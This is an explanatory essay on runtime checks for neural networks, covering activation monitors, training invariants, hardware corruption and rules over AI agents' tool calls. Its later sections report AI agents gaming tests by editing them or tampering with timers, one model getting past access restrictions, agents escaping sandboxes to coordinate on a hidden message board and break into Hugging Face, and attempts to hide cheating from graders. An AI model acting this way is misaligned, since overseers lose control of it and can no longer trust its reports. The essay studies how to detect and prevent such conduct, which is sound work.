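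However, a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore argue that researchers should judge monitors by the wrong answers they catch. This is a much harder test. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) reports that existing methods scored only about 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance, on ordinary mistakes with small photographs. The paper's own method averaged 0.79 over three training runs, but the individual scores were 0.96, 0.91 and 0.50. Ferreira and colleagues also found conflicting results across the field, and no agreement on which layers to monitor.

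Engineers could write better rules if they knew what the activations meant. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) studied a network that locates runway corners in camera images. A single neuron rarely corresponds to one recognisable thing, so they looked for combinations of activations that do. They found 512, which they call atoms. Some respond to parts of the runway scene and behave the same way in images from two simulators and two satellite sources. Others respond to style, such as haze or the colours of a particular simulator.

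Their monitor checks whether enough of the relevant atoms are active, and discards the network's answer if too few are. This is close to a trivial assertion, since a network given an image of a runway should detect some of the runway's parts. The monitor reached an AUC of 0.96 using only 34 of the atoms, though on an artificial dataset. There is demand for such checks, since European aviation guidance already calls for developers to monitor a network's internal picture of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs.

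### A conventional guard around the network

Engineers can also check the machine that the network controls instead of the network itself. According to Hollander, automated vehicles typically combine learned components with a rule-based monitor and a backup system, much like the Simplex design. The monitor can compare the car's stopping distance with the laser-measured distance to an obstacle and trigger the brakes in time, even if the network commands the car to accelerate.

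The guard works only for rules that simple sensors can check. A guard that braked equally hard for every object would make the car almost unusable. To treat pedestrians and vehicles differently, it would need to distinguish them, probably using information from a neural network.

Dario and colleagues show how a guard can work with other monitors in a system that detects runways. The guard uses position and attitude sensors to check that the aircraft is on a normal approach, for example descending at an angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and rolling by no more than 10 degrees either way. Engineers can verify these rules in the conventional way. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in the network's training data met the rules, so the researchers removed the rest before training.

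The guard can't detect fog or a blurred lens, because neither changes the aircraft's position. A second monitor therefore compares four simple properties of each image, including brightness, with their usual ranges in training. A third checks whether the network's activations fall inside boxes like those of Henzinger and colleagues. Dario and colleagues measure the share of dangerous images that each monitor rejects and the share of safe images it rejects. The second figure matters because a monitor that rejected every image would catch every dangerous one but make the system useless.

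### Which of the four reasons still apply

Simple checks work in ordinary systems partly because they don't depend on the cause of an error, and neither do checks on a network's outputs. A car might flicker in the output because the camera is noisy or because the training data contained no cars covered in snow, and the same assertion catches the error in both cases. A guard that measures stopping distance doesn't depend on the cause either.

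The checks can still run on everything the system does, which matters even more for a network because most of what it processes in use has no label with the right answer. In 2020, Kang and colleagues estimated that Tesla's cars processed over 100 times more images in a day than the largest image dataset contained. An assertion can check every one of these images, which are far too many for people to label.

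Whether a check shares the network's mistakes depends on where its information comes from. A guard with its own laser is largely independent of a network that uses a camera. Two networks with different sensors are less independent if both learned from the same labels, since a mistake in the labels can affect both in the same way. An activation monitor depends most on the network, because it uses the network's activations and usually its training data. If every van in the training data is labelled as a car, the monitor will record that mistake as normal behaviour.

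The argument from rare legal states is the weakest for networks. Cheng and colleagues monitored 40 neurons in a network that reads handwritten digits, which have 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible patterns. The 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 of them, so a random pattern would pass the strictest check less than once in 18 million tries. Yet about 31% of the network's real mistakes passed. Mistakes tend to resemble normal behaviour; for example, an untidy 4 that looks like a 9 can also produce the activations of a 9. The patterns stored from training are also an incomplete list of legal ones, so the monitor flagged many correct answers.

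### What an alarm means when a check is soft

Most of these checks are soft assertions, which usually hold but can fail when nothing is wrong. A lamp post can hide a car for a frame, and an unfamiliar pattern can accompany a correct answer. An alarm from a soft assertion is only evidence of a mistake, and its strength depends partly on how common mistakes are.

The digit network misread 1.19% of its test images, or 119 in every 10,000. From the published percentages, Cheng and colleagues' monitor would have these results per 10,000 images:

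| Neurons that may differ from a stored pattern | Warnings | Warnings about wrong answers | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 |

At its strictest setting, the monitor catches 69% of the wrong answers and flags only 6.9% of the correct ones. But correct answers are so much more common that 684 of its 766 warnings are false. If *b* is the share of answers that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags and *f* the share of correct answers that it flags, the chance that a warning is real is

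*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* = 0.0119, *s* = 0.69 and *f* = 0.069, this is about 11%. Suppose engineers improve the network until it misreads only one image in 10,000, while the monitor still flags the same shares of right and wrong answers. In a million images, the monitor would flag 69 of the 100 mistakes and about 69,000 correct answers, so only about one warning in 1,000 would be real.

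The same effect would probably weaken the flicker assertion. Its warnings were nearly always right in 2020, when the network made many mistakes. With a much better network, a larger share of the remaining flickers would come from cars that really passed behind something.

Newer detectors still raise many false alarms. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ways to spot abnormal state transitions around agents that learn by trial and error. When set to catch 95% of abnormal transitions, the best four detectors also flagged 13% to 22% of normal ones. If one transition in 1,000 were abnormal, the best one would raise about 137 false alarms for every correct one.

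AUC measures only how well a monitor ranks cases, so a high AUC doesn't solve this problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which examines activation monitors for agents built on language models, cites a detector with an AUC of 0.998 that didn't necessarily identify malicious content. It also cites one with a score of 0.94 that could make an agent less successful when the system acted on its warnings.

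As with plausibility checks, a mild response to an alarm can still be worthwhile when most alarms are false. If one warning in ten is real, the monitor is a good way to choose images for a person to label, because choosing images at random from the digit test would find only about one mistake in every 84.

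## Checks on the training process and invariants learned from past runs

The program that trains a neural network is ordinary software, and engineers know many rules it should obey, even though nobody can say what the activations inside the trained network should be. In each iteration of a loop, the program runs a batch of examples through the network and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Finally, a component called the optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

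### Why the loss can fall while something is broken

Engineers mostly judge a training run by its loss. Unfortunately, the loss usually falls even when part of the program is wrong, because the optimizer makes the best of whatever data and gradients it receives. Suppose a tenth of the labels in a dataset with ten classes are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine. Without memorising the errors, the lowest average loss a network can reach is

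−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln(0.1/9) ≈ 0.54.

An untrained network starts with a loss of about 2.30, so the loss falls by three quarters and then levels off, as it might on correct but difficult data.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a more expensive case. In 2022 the AI company Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 graphics processors (GPUs) over three and a half months. The engineers split most of the model's layers between GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of some small layers. These copies should have stayed identical, but a bug made the optimizer limit the size of updates for the first GPU's copy and not the others, so they drifted apart. The loss looked healthy because each GPU kept training with its own copy.

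The engineers noticed the bug after ten days, while investigating a different problem. Otherwise they might not have found it until they merged the copies into a finished model. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model, where merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and 4.7% after 4,000.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 88 silent training errors with known causes. Users' code and the training frameworks each accounted for 32%, and hardware for 12%. In one case, a user forgot to clear the gradients before calculating new ones, so the gradients accumulated from step to step.

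Some invariants require values to differ. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), Hugging Face had trained a later model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) before tracing its poor results to the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The GPUs in a group shared one seed, when each should have had its own. The company had to restart the run, but a one-line check at the first step that the seeds differed could have prevented this.

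### Five cheap checks

Practitioners have collected simple checks that catch many such faults early. These are five of them:

| Check | Faults it can catch |
|---|---|
| The starting loss of a classifier with *k* classes is near ln *k* | Badly scaled starting weights, a wrong number of classes |
| The network can memorise one small batch | Gradients that never reach the weights, an optimizer that changes nothing |
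| Weights that should be identical across machines are identical | Missed or unequal updates, as in BLOOM |
| No value is infinite or NaN | Overflow, division by zero |
| Predicted class frequencies match the observed ones | Skewed sampling, a mix-up between lists of classes |

The first check is that a classifier's loss before training is close to ln *k*, where *k* is the number of classes. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right class, and an untrained network should give each class a probability of about 1/*k*. The starting loss should therefore be about 2.30 for ten classes and about 10.8 for a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens. A much higher starting loss means that the untrained network gives too much probability to wrong classes.

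The last check works because the final layer of most classifiers has an adjustable constant for each class. The gradient for that constant is the average predicted probability of the class minus the class's share of the data, and training pushes this difference towards zero. So if 90% of the training photos show cats, the trained network's predictions on those photos should average about 90% cat. But a bug that shuffles the labels among the photos leaves the share at 90%, so the check still passes. The network may also memorise a small batch of shuffled labels.

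Andrej Karpathy's 2019 blog post *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* helped popularise the memorisation test, which can use as few as two examples. Karpathy also recommends training a second network with every input set to zero. If the network trained on the real inputs does no better, it isn't learning anything from them.

Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, measured how well such checks work by planting 17 kinds of silent bug in healthy networks. On 191 networks not used to tune the tool, a set of 18 checks detected 78% of the bugs, while testing whether the network could memorise one batch detected only 22%. A network can memorise a batch even if it ignores half of each input or mixes up the examples. Gwardys both wrote the checks and chose the bugs, so the detection rate for real bugs is probably lower than 78%. A tool that tests a model before training starts could detect only 3 of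 the 18 real errors that Jiang and colleagues had published.

One of the 18 checks requires that the network's answer for one example doesn't depend on the others in the batch. The tool replaces the first example with a copy of the second, and the outputs for all the other examples should stay the same. This check failed on GCViT, an image network in the widely used library timm. The code was applying information from one image to parts of another, so a photo's scores could change with the other photos in the batch, and nobody could have seen this in the loss.

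The same check failed on CLIP, which compares every picture in a batch with every caption, because its examples are supposed to affect each other. The first version of Gwardys' tool reported a failure on 21 of 103 networks presumed healthy. After corrections this fell to 4, one of which was caused by the real bug in GCViT.

### Inferring rules from recorded runs

Somebody has to think of each of these checks and update it when the training software changes. A tool can instead extract rules from runs that seemed to go well. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins et al., 2007) describes such a tool for ordinary programs. Daikon has 75 templates, such as "*x* is never zero", "*x* ≤ *y*" and "*y* = *ax* + *b*", and fills them with the program's variables to produce candidate rules. It discards every candidate that a recorded run violates, then drops any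 remaining ones that could easily have held by chance.

Suppose a lift serves five floors and carries up to eight people. A log records these values each time it starts:

| Start | Floor | Target | Passengers | Lock contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | locked |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | locked |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | locked |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | locked |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | locked |

The next table applies a simplified version of Daikon's method to five candidate rules. The method keeps a rule only if values picked at random from the possible ones would have less than a 5% chance of satisfying it in all five rows.

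| Candidate rule | Violated? | Chance of surviving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is above the floor | At start 2 | – | Discard |
| There are fewer passengers than the floor number | At start 1 | – | Discard |
| The contact reads "locked" | No | (1/2)⁵ ≈ 3% | Keep |
| The target differs from the floor | No | (4/5)⁵ ≈ 33% | Too little evidence |
| There is at least one passenger | No | (8/9)⁵ ≈ 55% | Too little evidence |

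The fourth rule is correct and would pass the 5% limit after 14 starts. The fifth is false, because an empty lift often moves to collect somebody. But if the testers always ride in the lift, the fifth rule will also pass, after 26 starts, and more tests of the same kind will make it look more certain. The calculation only rules out coincidence among random values, so it can't correct for tests that never include an empty lift.

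Ernst and colleagues therefore call the results "likely invariants". In their example, a program that stores a stack of items, Daikon reported that no stored item was ever null (empty). The program allowed null items, but the tests had never stored one. The false rule was still useful because it revealed a gap in the tests. A programmer can use a proof tool to check whether a rule holds for every possible run. In experiments with Java programs, such a tool proved over 95% of Daikon's rules.

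Bugs in the recorded runs can also keep Daikon from producing a useful check. If a programming error made the lift start with its doors unlocked every time, Daikon would infer that the contact always reads "open", and that rule would raise an alarm once somebody fixed the bug. If the lift started with its doors unlocked only once among thousands of normal starts, Daikon would discard the correct rule because that one start violates it.

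### How TrainCheck learns rules for training

TrainCheck, the tool that Jiang and colleagues built, applies this idea to training programs. It records calls to the training libraries and changes to the model and optimizer, and has templates for five kinds of rule:

- Two values stay equal.
- One event always happens during another, such as the weights changing during an optimizer step.
- Certain calls happen together and in a fixed order.
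- The arguments to a function stay the same, or differ, from call to call.
- A function's output meets a stated condition.

Many useful rules hold only in some circumstances. In recordings of a training run that split its layers as BLOOM's did, the rule that weights are equal across GPUs failed 38 times for every time it held, because most layers were split and their parts were supposed to differ. A method that discards a rule at its first violation, or keeps only rules that usually hold, would lose the rule that catches the BLOOM bug.

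TrainCheck instead searches for a precondition, a set of conditions under which the rule always holds. It lists the conditions that all the passing comparisons share. In a simplified example, these are that the layer isn't split, that the two copies belong to different GPU processes, and that both are in GPU memory. The last is also true of every failing comparison, so TrainCheck drops it. The other two exclude all the failures and become the precondition. If the shared conditions don't exclude all the failures, TrainCheck divides the passing comparisons into groups and tries again. It discards the rule if that fails too.

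The recordings can come from much smaller runs than the one an engineer wants to check. Jiang and colleagues never used more than four GPUs or 100 steps, and two GPUs were enough to learn the BLOOM rule. That recording came from an official example that used a different optimizer and didn't have the bug.

### What TrainCheck caught

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors and ran TrainCheck on each. It detected 18, all within one training step of the fault first occurring. In the BLOOM case, the faulty limit took effect at the second step and TrainCheck reported unequal weights at the third. Its reports identified the exact cause of 10 of the 18 errors and a point close to the cause of the other 8.

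Six of the 20 errors came from the earlier study of 88 errors, which had helped the researchers choose their templates. The other 14 are a fairer test, and TrainCheck caught 12 of them. The two it missed were a trainer that miscalculated the number of steps and so stopped early, and a fault confined to the code that saves the model. Both involved variables that TrainCheck doesn't record.

Detectors that looked for spikes, bad trends and statistical anomalies in the usual signals (loss, accuracy and gradient size) did much worse, catching only 2 errors between them. In both cases, the model had stopped learning altogether. Two research tools that check the dimensions of data caught 1 error.

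The researchers measured false alarms on 63 training programs without known bugs. With rules from five or six similar programs, the false alarm rate stayed below 2% in every category, and with two or three it stayed below 5%. There can still be many alarms to read, because six programs can produce about 3,000 rules. In one investigation of a real bug, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 48 were irrelevant. Some of the irrelevant ones came from a rule that a setting must equal 0.5, because it did in the example program. Jiang and colleagues found such alarms easy to dismiss, since they clustered in recognisable groups.

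Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%. The worst case was a toy program that took 1.6 times as long, because its steps were so short that recording them took much of the time. Learning the rules took 38 hours for the largest set of recordings, but a team can do it before training starts.

TrainCheck also helped find the causes of six new bugs, three of which developers have since fixed. Users had already noticed and reported the symptoms, so these cases are better evidence of the tool's ability to diagnose faults than to discover them. In one case, a user's model stopped learning after it was changed to run on several GPUs. TrainCheck reported that the optimizer's steps no longer changed any weights. The user had created the optimizer before a library replaced the model's weights with new ones, so the optimizer still referred to the old ones.

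The tool can record only Python code, and it interferes with a common way of speeding that code up. It stores a short fingerprint of each set of weights, so it can check whether two sets are equal but not whether their values are sensible. It also can't learn rules about features that its examples never use. Only 1 of 15 tutorial programs for one library used a design that splits a model into specialised parts, so a random choice of tutorials would probably miss errors in such models.

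### Processors that give wrong answers

A training program can also go wrong without a bug in its code. In silent data corruption, a processor returns a wrong number without reporting an error. In its first *Gemini* report (2023), Google expected this to affect training every week or two. Figures from Meta suggest a similar rate. With 16,000 GPUs, Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours and attributed 1.4% of these failures to silent corruption in GPUs, or about one every eight days.

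In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Only a quarter had shown the fault in tests before going into service, while 40% first showed it about a year later. Some failed only on particular calculations or ranges of numbers, and standard hardware tests missed more than 60% of the company's defective GPUs. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same saved model. The loss spiked at different steps in six runs and stayed normal in the other four. A software bug would usually have caused a spike at the same step in every run.

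ByteDance's diagnostic system, SDCHunter, relies on the simple rule that two healthy sets of GPUs given the same data must produce exactly the same bits. When a training run looks suspicious, the system goes back to a saved model, gives the same batches to two halves of the cluster and compares fingerprints of the results that pass between groups of layers. As with Schiaparelli's radar and inertial unit, a mismatch doesn't show which side is wrong, so the system uses a third set of GPUs to identify it if necessary. Engineers can then remove the suspect machines, resume training and find the faulty GPU later.

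Healthy GPUs normally don't give identical results, so the rule alone would raise constant false alarms. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. To make the results identical, ByteDance fixed the order of every calculation and message, with almost no effect on speed.

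SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by the time of the paper, and its first stage added less than 4% to running time. In a comparison on confirmed defective GPUs, monitoring the loss and gradient size detected 25% of them, while SDCHunter detected all of them. This is weak evidence, because a defective GPU that SDCHunter missed might never have been confirmed and included in the comparison. It caught 91% of planted faults. SDCHunter starts only after someone or something notices a problem, so it could miss a fault that never visibly disturbs the run. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that such faults can pull a model's weights away from their correct values while the loss stays similar.

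Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report describes a similar method, which repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each processor. About 0.25% of steps triggered a repeat, and 6% of the repeats revealed real corruption. That is roughly 15 corrupted steps and 235 false alarms in every 100,000 steps. Each false alarm leads to only one repeated step, because the system excludes a processor only if the repeat reveals a fault.

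Engineers can also check a single calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If *C* = *AB* and *e* is a column of ones, then *Ce* must equal *A*(*Be*), and both are much quicker to calculate than *C*. For example, with

*A* = [1 2; 3 4] and *B* = [5 6; 7 8],

the correct product is *C* = [19 22; 43 50], and its rows add up to 41 and 93. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by those two numbers also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty processor returned 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42 and the check would fail. If it returned 20 and 21 in that row, the errors would cancel and the check would pass.

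Rounding makes the two sides of this check differ slightly even on a healthy processor, so engineers have to allow some difference. The standard formula for choosing this tolerance breaks down at the low precision common in training. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, instead measured the differences on a healthy GPU and set a tolerance intended to give one false alarm per million multiplications. The check then caught 76% of single bit flips in the exponent, but none of 600 samples with flips in the least significant bits.

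Real faults may be harder still to catch. Khosla cites an earlier study in which a checksum missed the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty machines, apparently because the errors were small enough to be mistaken for rounding error. Flipping single bits also imitates real faults imperfectly. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults inside a GPU's circuits, found that only a minority of the bit-flip errors involved a single bit.

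Two other methods concentrate on the errors most likely to harm training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) presents a method that looks for suspicious weight updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This worked well on language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that some calculations in a language model are much more sensitive to faults than others. Its method repeats only a sensitive part of the work and monitors some of the rest. This kept training close to normal despite deliberately introduced faults and increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

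## Checks on the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a payment service or a command line, that it uses to carry out a task in many steps. Engineers have plenty of rules for the model's actions, though none for the activations inside it. To open a file, run a command, send a message or connect to another computer, the model produces a tool call, a short request that names a tool and the values to give it. The software around the model carries out these requests, and it can record every call and refuse some of them. Most people could write sensible rules for this software, such as requiring a refund to go to the card used for the purchase.

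Calls to some tools are easier to check than calls to others. A payment call contains little more than an amount and an account number, while a single command-line call can run a program of any length.

### Rules over tool calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for rules that check an AI agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for approval. A rule can also stop the task, carry out a fixed action or make the model reconsider its plan.

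The researchers gave an agent that writes Python programs 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and it tried to run a program for 422 of them. In two categories, the programs didn't contain the flaw that the instructions asked for, so there was nothing to flag. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless.

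In a test of an agent that controls a robot arm, the rules prevented every dangerous action. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto things that can safely get wet, covered 96 risky cases. The share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds to complete a task.

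Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks, so the results don't show how well the rules would catch a hazard that nobody had described. They also had OpenAI's o1 language model write rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, and those rules caught 87% of the risky programs among the rest. Some of o1's rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples, while another was too broad and banned all pouring, including to water a houseplant.

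### No payment before a confirmation

Many rules for agents depend on what happened earlier, as the lift rule about closed doors did. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system with a "before" operator for such rules. Whenever the model proposes a tool call, the system checks whether adding that call to the trace would break a rule. If it would, the model has to propose something else.

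Take the rule "no payment before a confirmation". The obvious version requires only that the user has confirmed something at some earlier point. After one confirmation, the agent could then pay anybody any amount. A better version counts. For every account *r* and amount *x*, at every step,

payments of *x* to *r* ≤ confirmations of *x* to *r*.

The next table applies this to an agent that pays bills. Each count is for payments of £100 to Bob's account and includes the event in its row.

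| Step | Event | Confirmations | Payments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads Bob's invoice | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| 2 | User confirms £100 to Bob's account | 1 | 0 | Record |
| 3 | Agent pays £100 to Bob's account | 1 | 1 | Allow |
| 4 | Agent pays £100 to Bob's account again | 1 | 2 | Block |

The obvious version of the rule would have allowed the second payment. The rule identifies Bob by account number because the user may know several people called Bob. If the first payment fails and the agent tries again, the monitor will raise a false alarm unless it counts only successful payments.

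The confirmation has to come from the user, for instance through a button that the agent can't press. If the monitor accepts the agent's message that the user has agreed, it is checking the agent's output against more of the agent's output, like a lift door check that reads the lock contact twice.

Kamath and colleagues tested their system on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Without it, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 83.7%. In one case, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase, and Claude tried to send it there although its instructions forbade this. With the system on, both models followed the rules every time. They also completed slightly more tasks within the rules, and Claude's rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2%.

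The perfect score follows from the design, because the system blocks every call that breaks one of its rules. The score shows that the enforcement works, but somebody still has to translate the company's policy into rules correctly.

### What a passing score hides

Developers often grade an agent by the result of its task rather than the steps it took. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline agent that helped a customer cancel two duplicate bookings. The benchmark gave it full marks because the database ended in the right state. The paper's own tool uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and check the trace against them. It found that the agent had never looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. This omission did no harm here, but it would have if a cancellation had failed without an error message. Most of the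 other violations were trivial in the everyday sense, such as a remark that the new itinerary made more sense.

Other procedural violations are more serious. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline runs in which GPT-5 got full marks but a language model flagged a procedural violation. A closer look confirmed 30 of them. In some runs, GPT-5 offered compensation that the airline's policy didn't allow, and in others it gave customers the wrong rules about cancellation or insurance.

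A passing score can be evidence of cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests supplied with programming tasks so that they contradict the written task. If a function should return 2 for a certain input, the altered test might check for 3. The models were told to follow the written task and to stop and report any faulty test. An honest solution therefore fails, and any pass shows that the model broke its instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing a special case for the tested input. The method is similar to fault seeding, but puts the fault in the test instead of the program.

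GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of the impossible tasks in one set based on real software projects, but only 2.9% in a set of short, self-contained problems. These rates are for 2025 models and are weak evidence about current ones, but the remedies are more likely to remain useful. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, though the models then did worse on ordinary tasks. On another set of impossible tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to stop and flag the task for a human reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

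Zhong and colleagues also tried language models as monitors, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger projects. Cheating on the altered tests can be detected without a monitor, because only solutions that cheat can pass them.

A simple check against hardware limits can also expose cheating. Zhong and colleagues cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that some models tampered with the clock function used to time their programs. Suppose a program has to read 8 gigabytes from memory that delivers 2,000 gigabytes a second. It needs at least 4 milliseconds, so a recorded time of 0.1 milliseconds means that the clock is wrong or the program skipped some of the work.

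### Misalignment as a kind of bug

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what people intended. Yoav Hollander, who helped invent coverage-driven testing for chips and later applied it to vehicles, argued in 2026 that many misalignments resemble ordinary bugs. Some are specification bugs, like the delivery robot that blocked a kerb ramp. In others, the requirement was clear, but training didn't cover enough situations for the model to follow it reliably. Hollander excludes strategic deception, in which a system deliberately hides unwanted behaviour.

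In coverage-driven testing, engineers list the ways situations can differ, generate random scenarios across that range, check the behaviour in each and record which combinations they have tried. For an agent, the list might include who gave an instruction, whether it conflicts with another one, whether the action can be undone and how long the agent has been working. Testing every combination is usually impossible. Ten such dimensions with five values each give nearly 9.8 million combinations (5¹⁰). Hollander suggests starting with pairs of dimensions. In this example there are only 1,125 pairs of values, and each random scenario covers 45 of them.

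OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that shows what such a list could add. Researchers at OpenAI set a model built to work for long periods without supervision to improve a public benchmark, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions asked participants to submit results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past restrictions meant to prevent outside access, then followed the benchmark's instructions. The researchers' instruction was a trivial rule, equivalent to a list of permitted destinations with one entry.

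OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't captured this kind of behaviour. Hollander looked through the tests OpenAI has published for the Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave. The general clause about whose instructions take priority had 47 test prompts. The clause on instructions found in a tool's output had none, and neither did the clauses about confirming before an irreversible action. OpenAI says it measures agents' behaviour with internal tests, so the real gap may be smaller.

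OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can be unacceptable together. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. Hollander would also test situations similar to the known incidents, since a fix may work on those incidents but fail on variations of them.

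### The message board at OpenAI

A much more serious incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with an evaluation called ExploitGym. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them away from the internet and, in these tests, from each other. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test. They had been sharing information on an improvised message board inside an internal store of software packages. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in an independent investigation, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

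Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"*, which Hollander wrote before OpenAI published its full account, argues that the board went undetected for months because the checker that would have found it "did not exist". The technical report that OpenAI released in August 2026 shows that this is only partly right:

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
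| Late May | A team saw an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The board wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the package store's collapse under heavy use | Staff rebuilt the store, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
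| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the test and investigated |

Agents had a new board running by 8 July, and the break-in happened between 11 and 13 July. People had therefore seen the first board at least twice before the break-in. Hollander was right about the narrower point, since none of the alerts came from a check on whether separate agents were exchanging data. The tools monitored the network for ordinary signs of trouble, and responders found the board while trying to explain one of those signs.

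A trivial assertion could have raised the alarm much earlier. The agents were supposed to use the store to fetch software packages. If that was all they needed, OpenAI could have asserted that no agent writes to the store. The first known violation was on 20 April, 22 days before the first message on the board and nearly 12 weeks before the break-in. A broader rule, that nothing one run writes reaches another run, would also cover message boards elsewhere. Both rules are easy to think of in hindsight.

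OpenAI already had a more elaborate check, which used language models to monitor the chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts), but it hadn't switched this on for these evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has studied the incident closely since then.

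On 27 June the existing checker worked but people decided to carry on, so a new checker would not have helped. Schiaparelli's software also carried on after its radar check detected a problem. After the June incident, OpenAI began requiring responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing a test is a mild enough response that some false alarms are acceptable.

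Checking the test itself might have removed much of the motive. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying a broken task or stopping safely. A similar option reduced GPT-5's cheating on impossible tests. Hollander proposes going further by giving every agent a channel that always reaches a human, and by treating each report of a broken task as a reason to look for similar ones.

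### Systems that adapt to their checks

Adding an assertion to a chip's design doesn't change the chip, but a model may change if its developers train it on the results of a check. If they penalise the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the training equally rewards not cheating and cheating in ways that the monitor misses.

OpenAI found signs of the underlying problem in the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Agents sometimes earned rewards by probing parts of the system they weren't meant to use, and they did this more often as one training run progressed. In the evaluations, some agents also tried to alter their outputs or logs to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, and OpenAI found little sign that agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

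A check can lose its value even if developers never train on it directly. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching and correcting misaligned models, warns that each cycle of testing, retraining and testing again favours models that get past the tests. Let *a* be the chance that one attempt at training produces a well-behaved model, and *m* the chance that the check misses a misaligned one. If well-behaved models always pass and developers retrain until one does, the chance that the model they end up with is misaligned is

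(1 − *a*)*m* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*).

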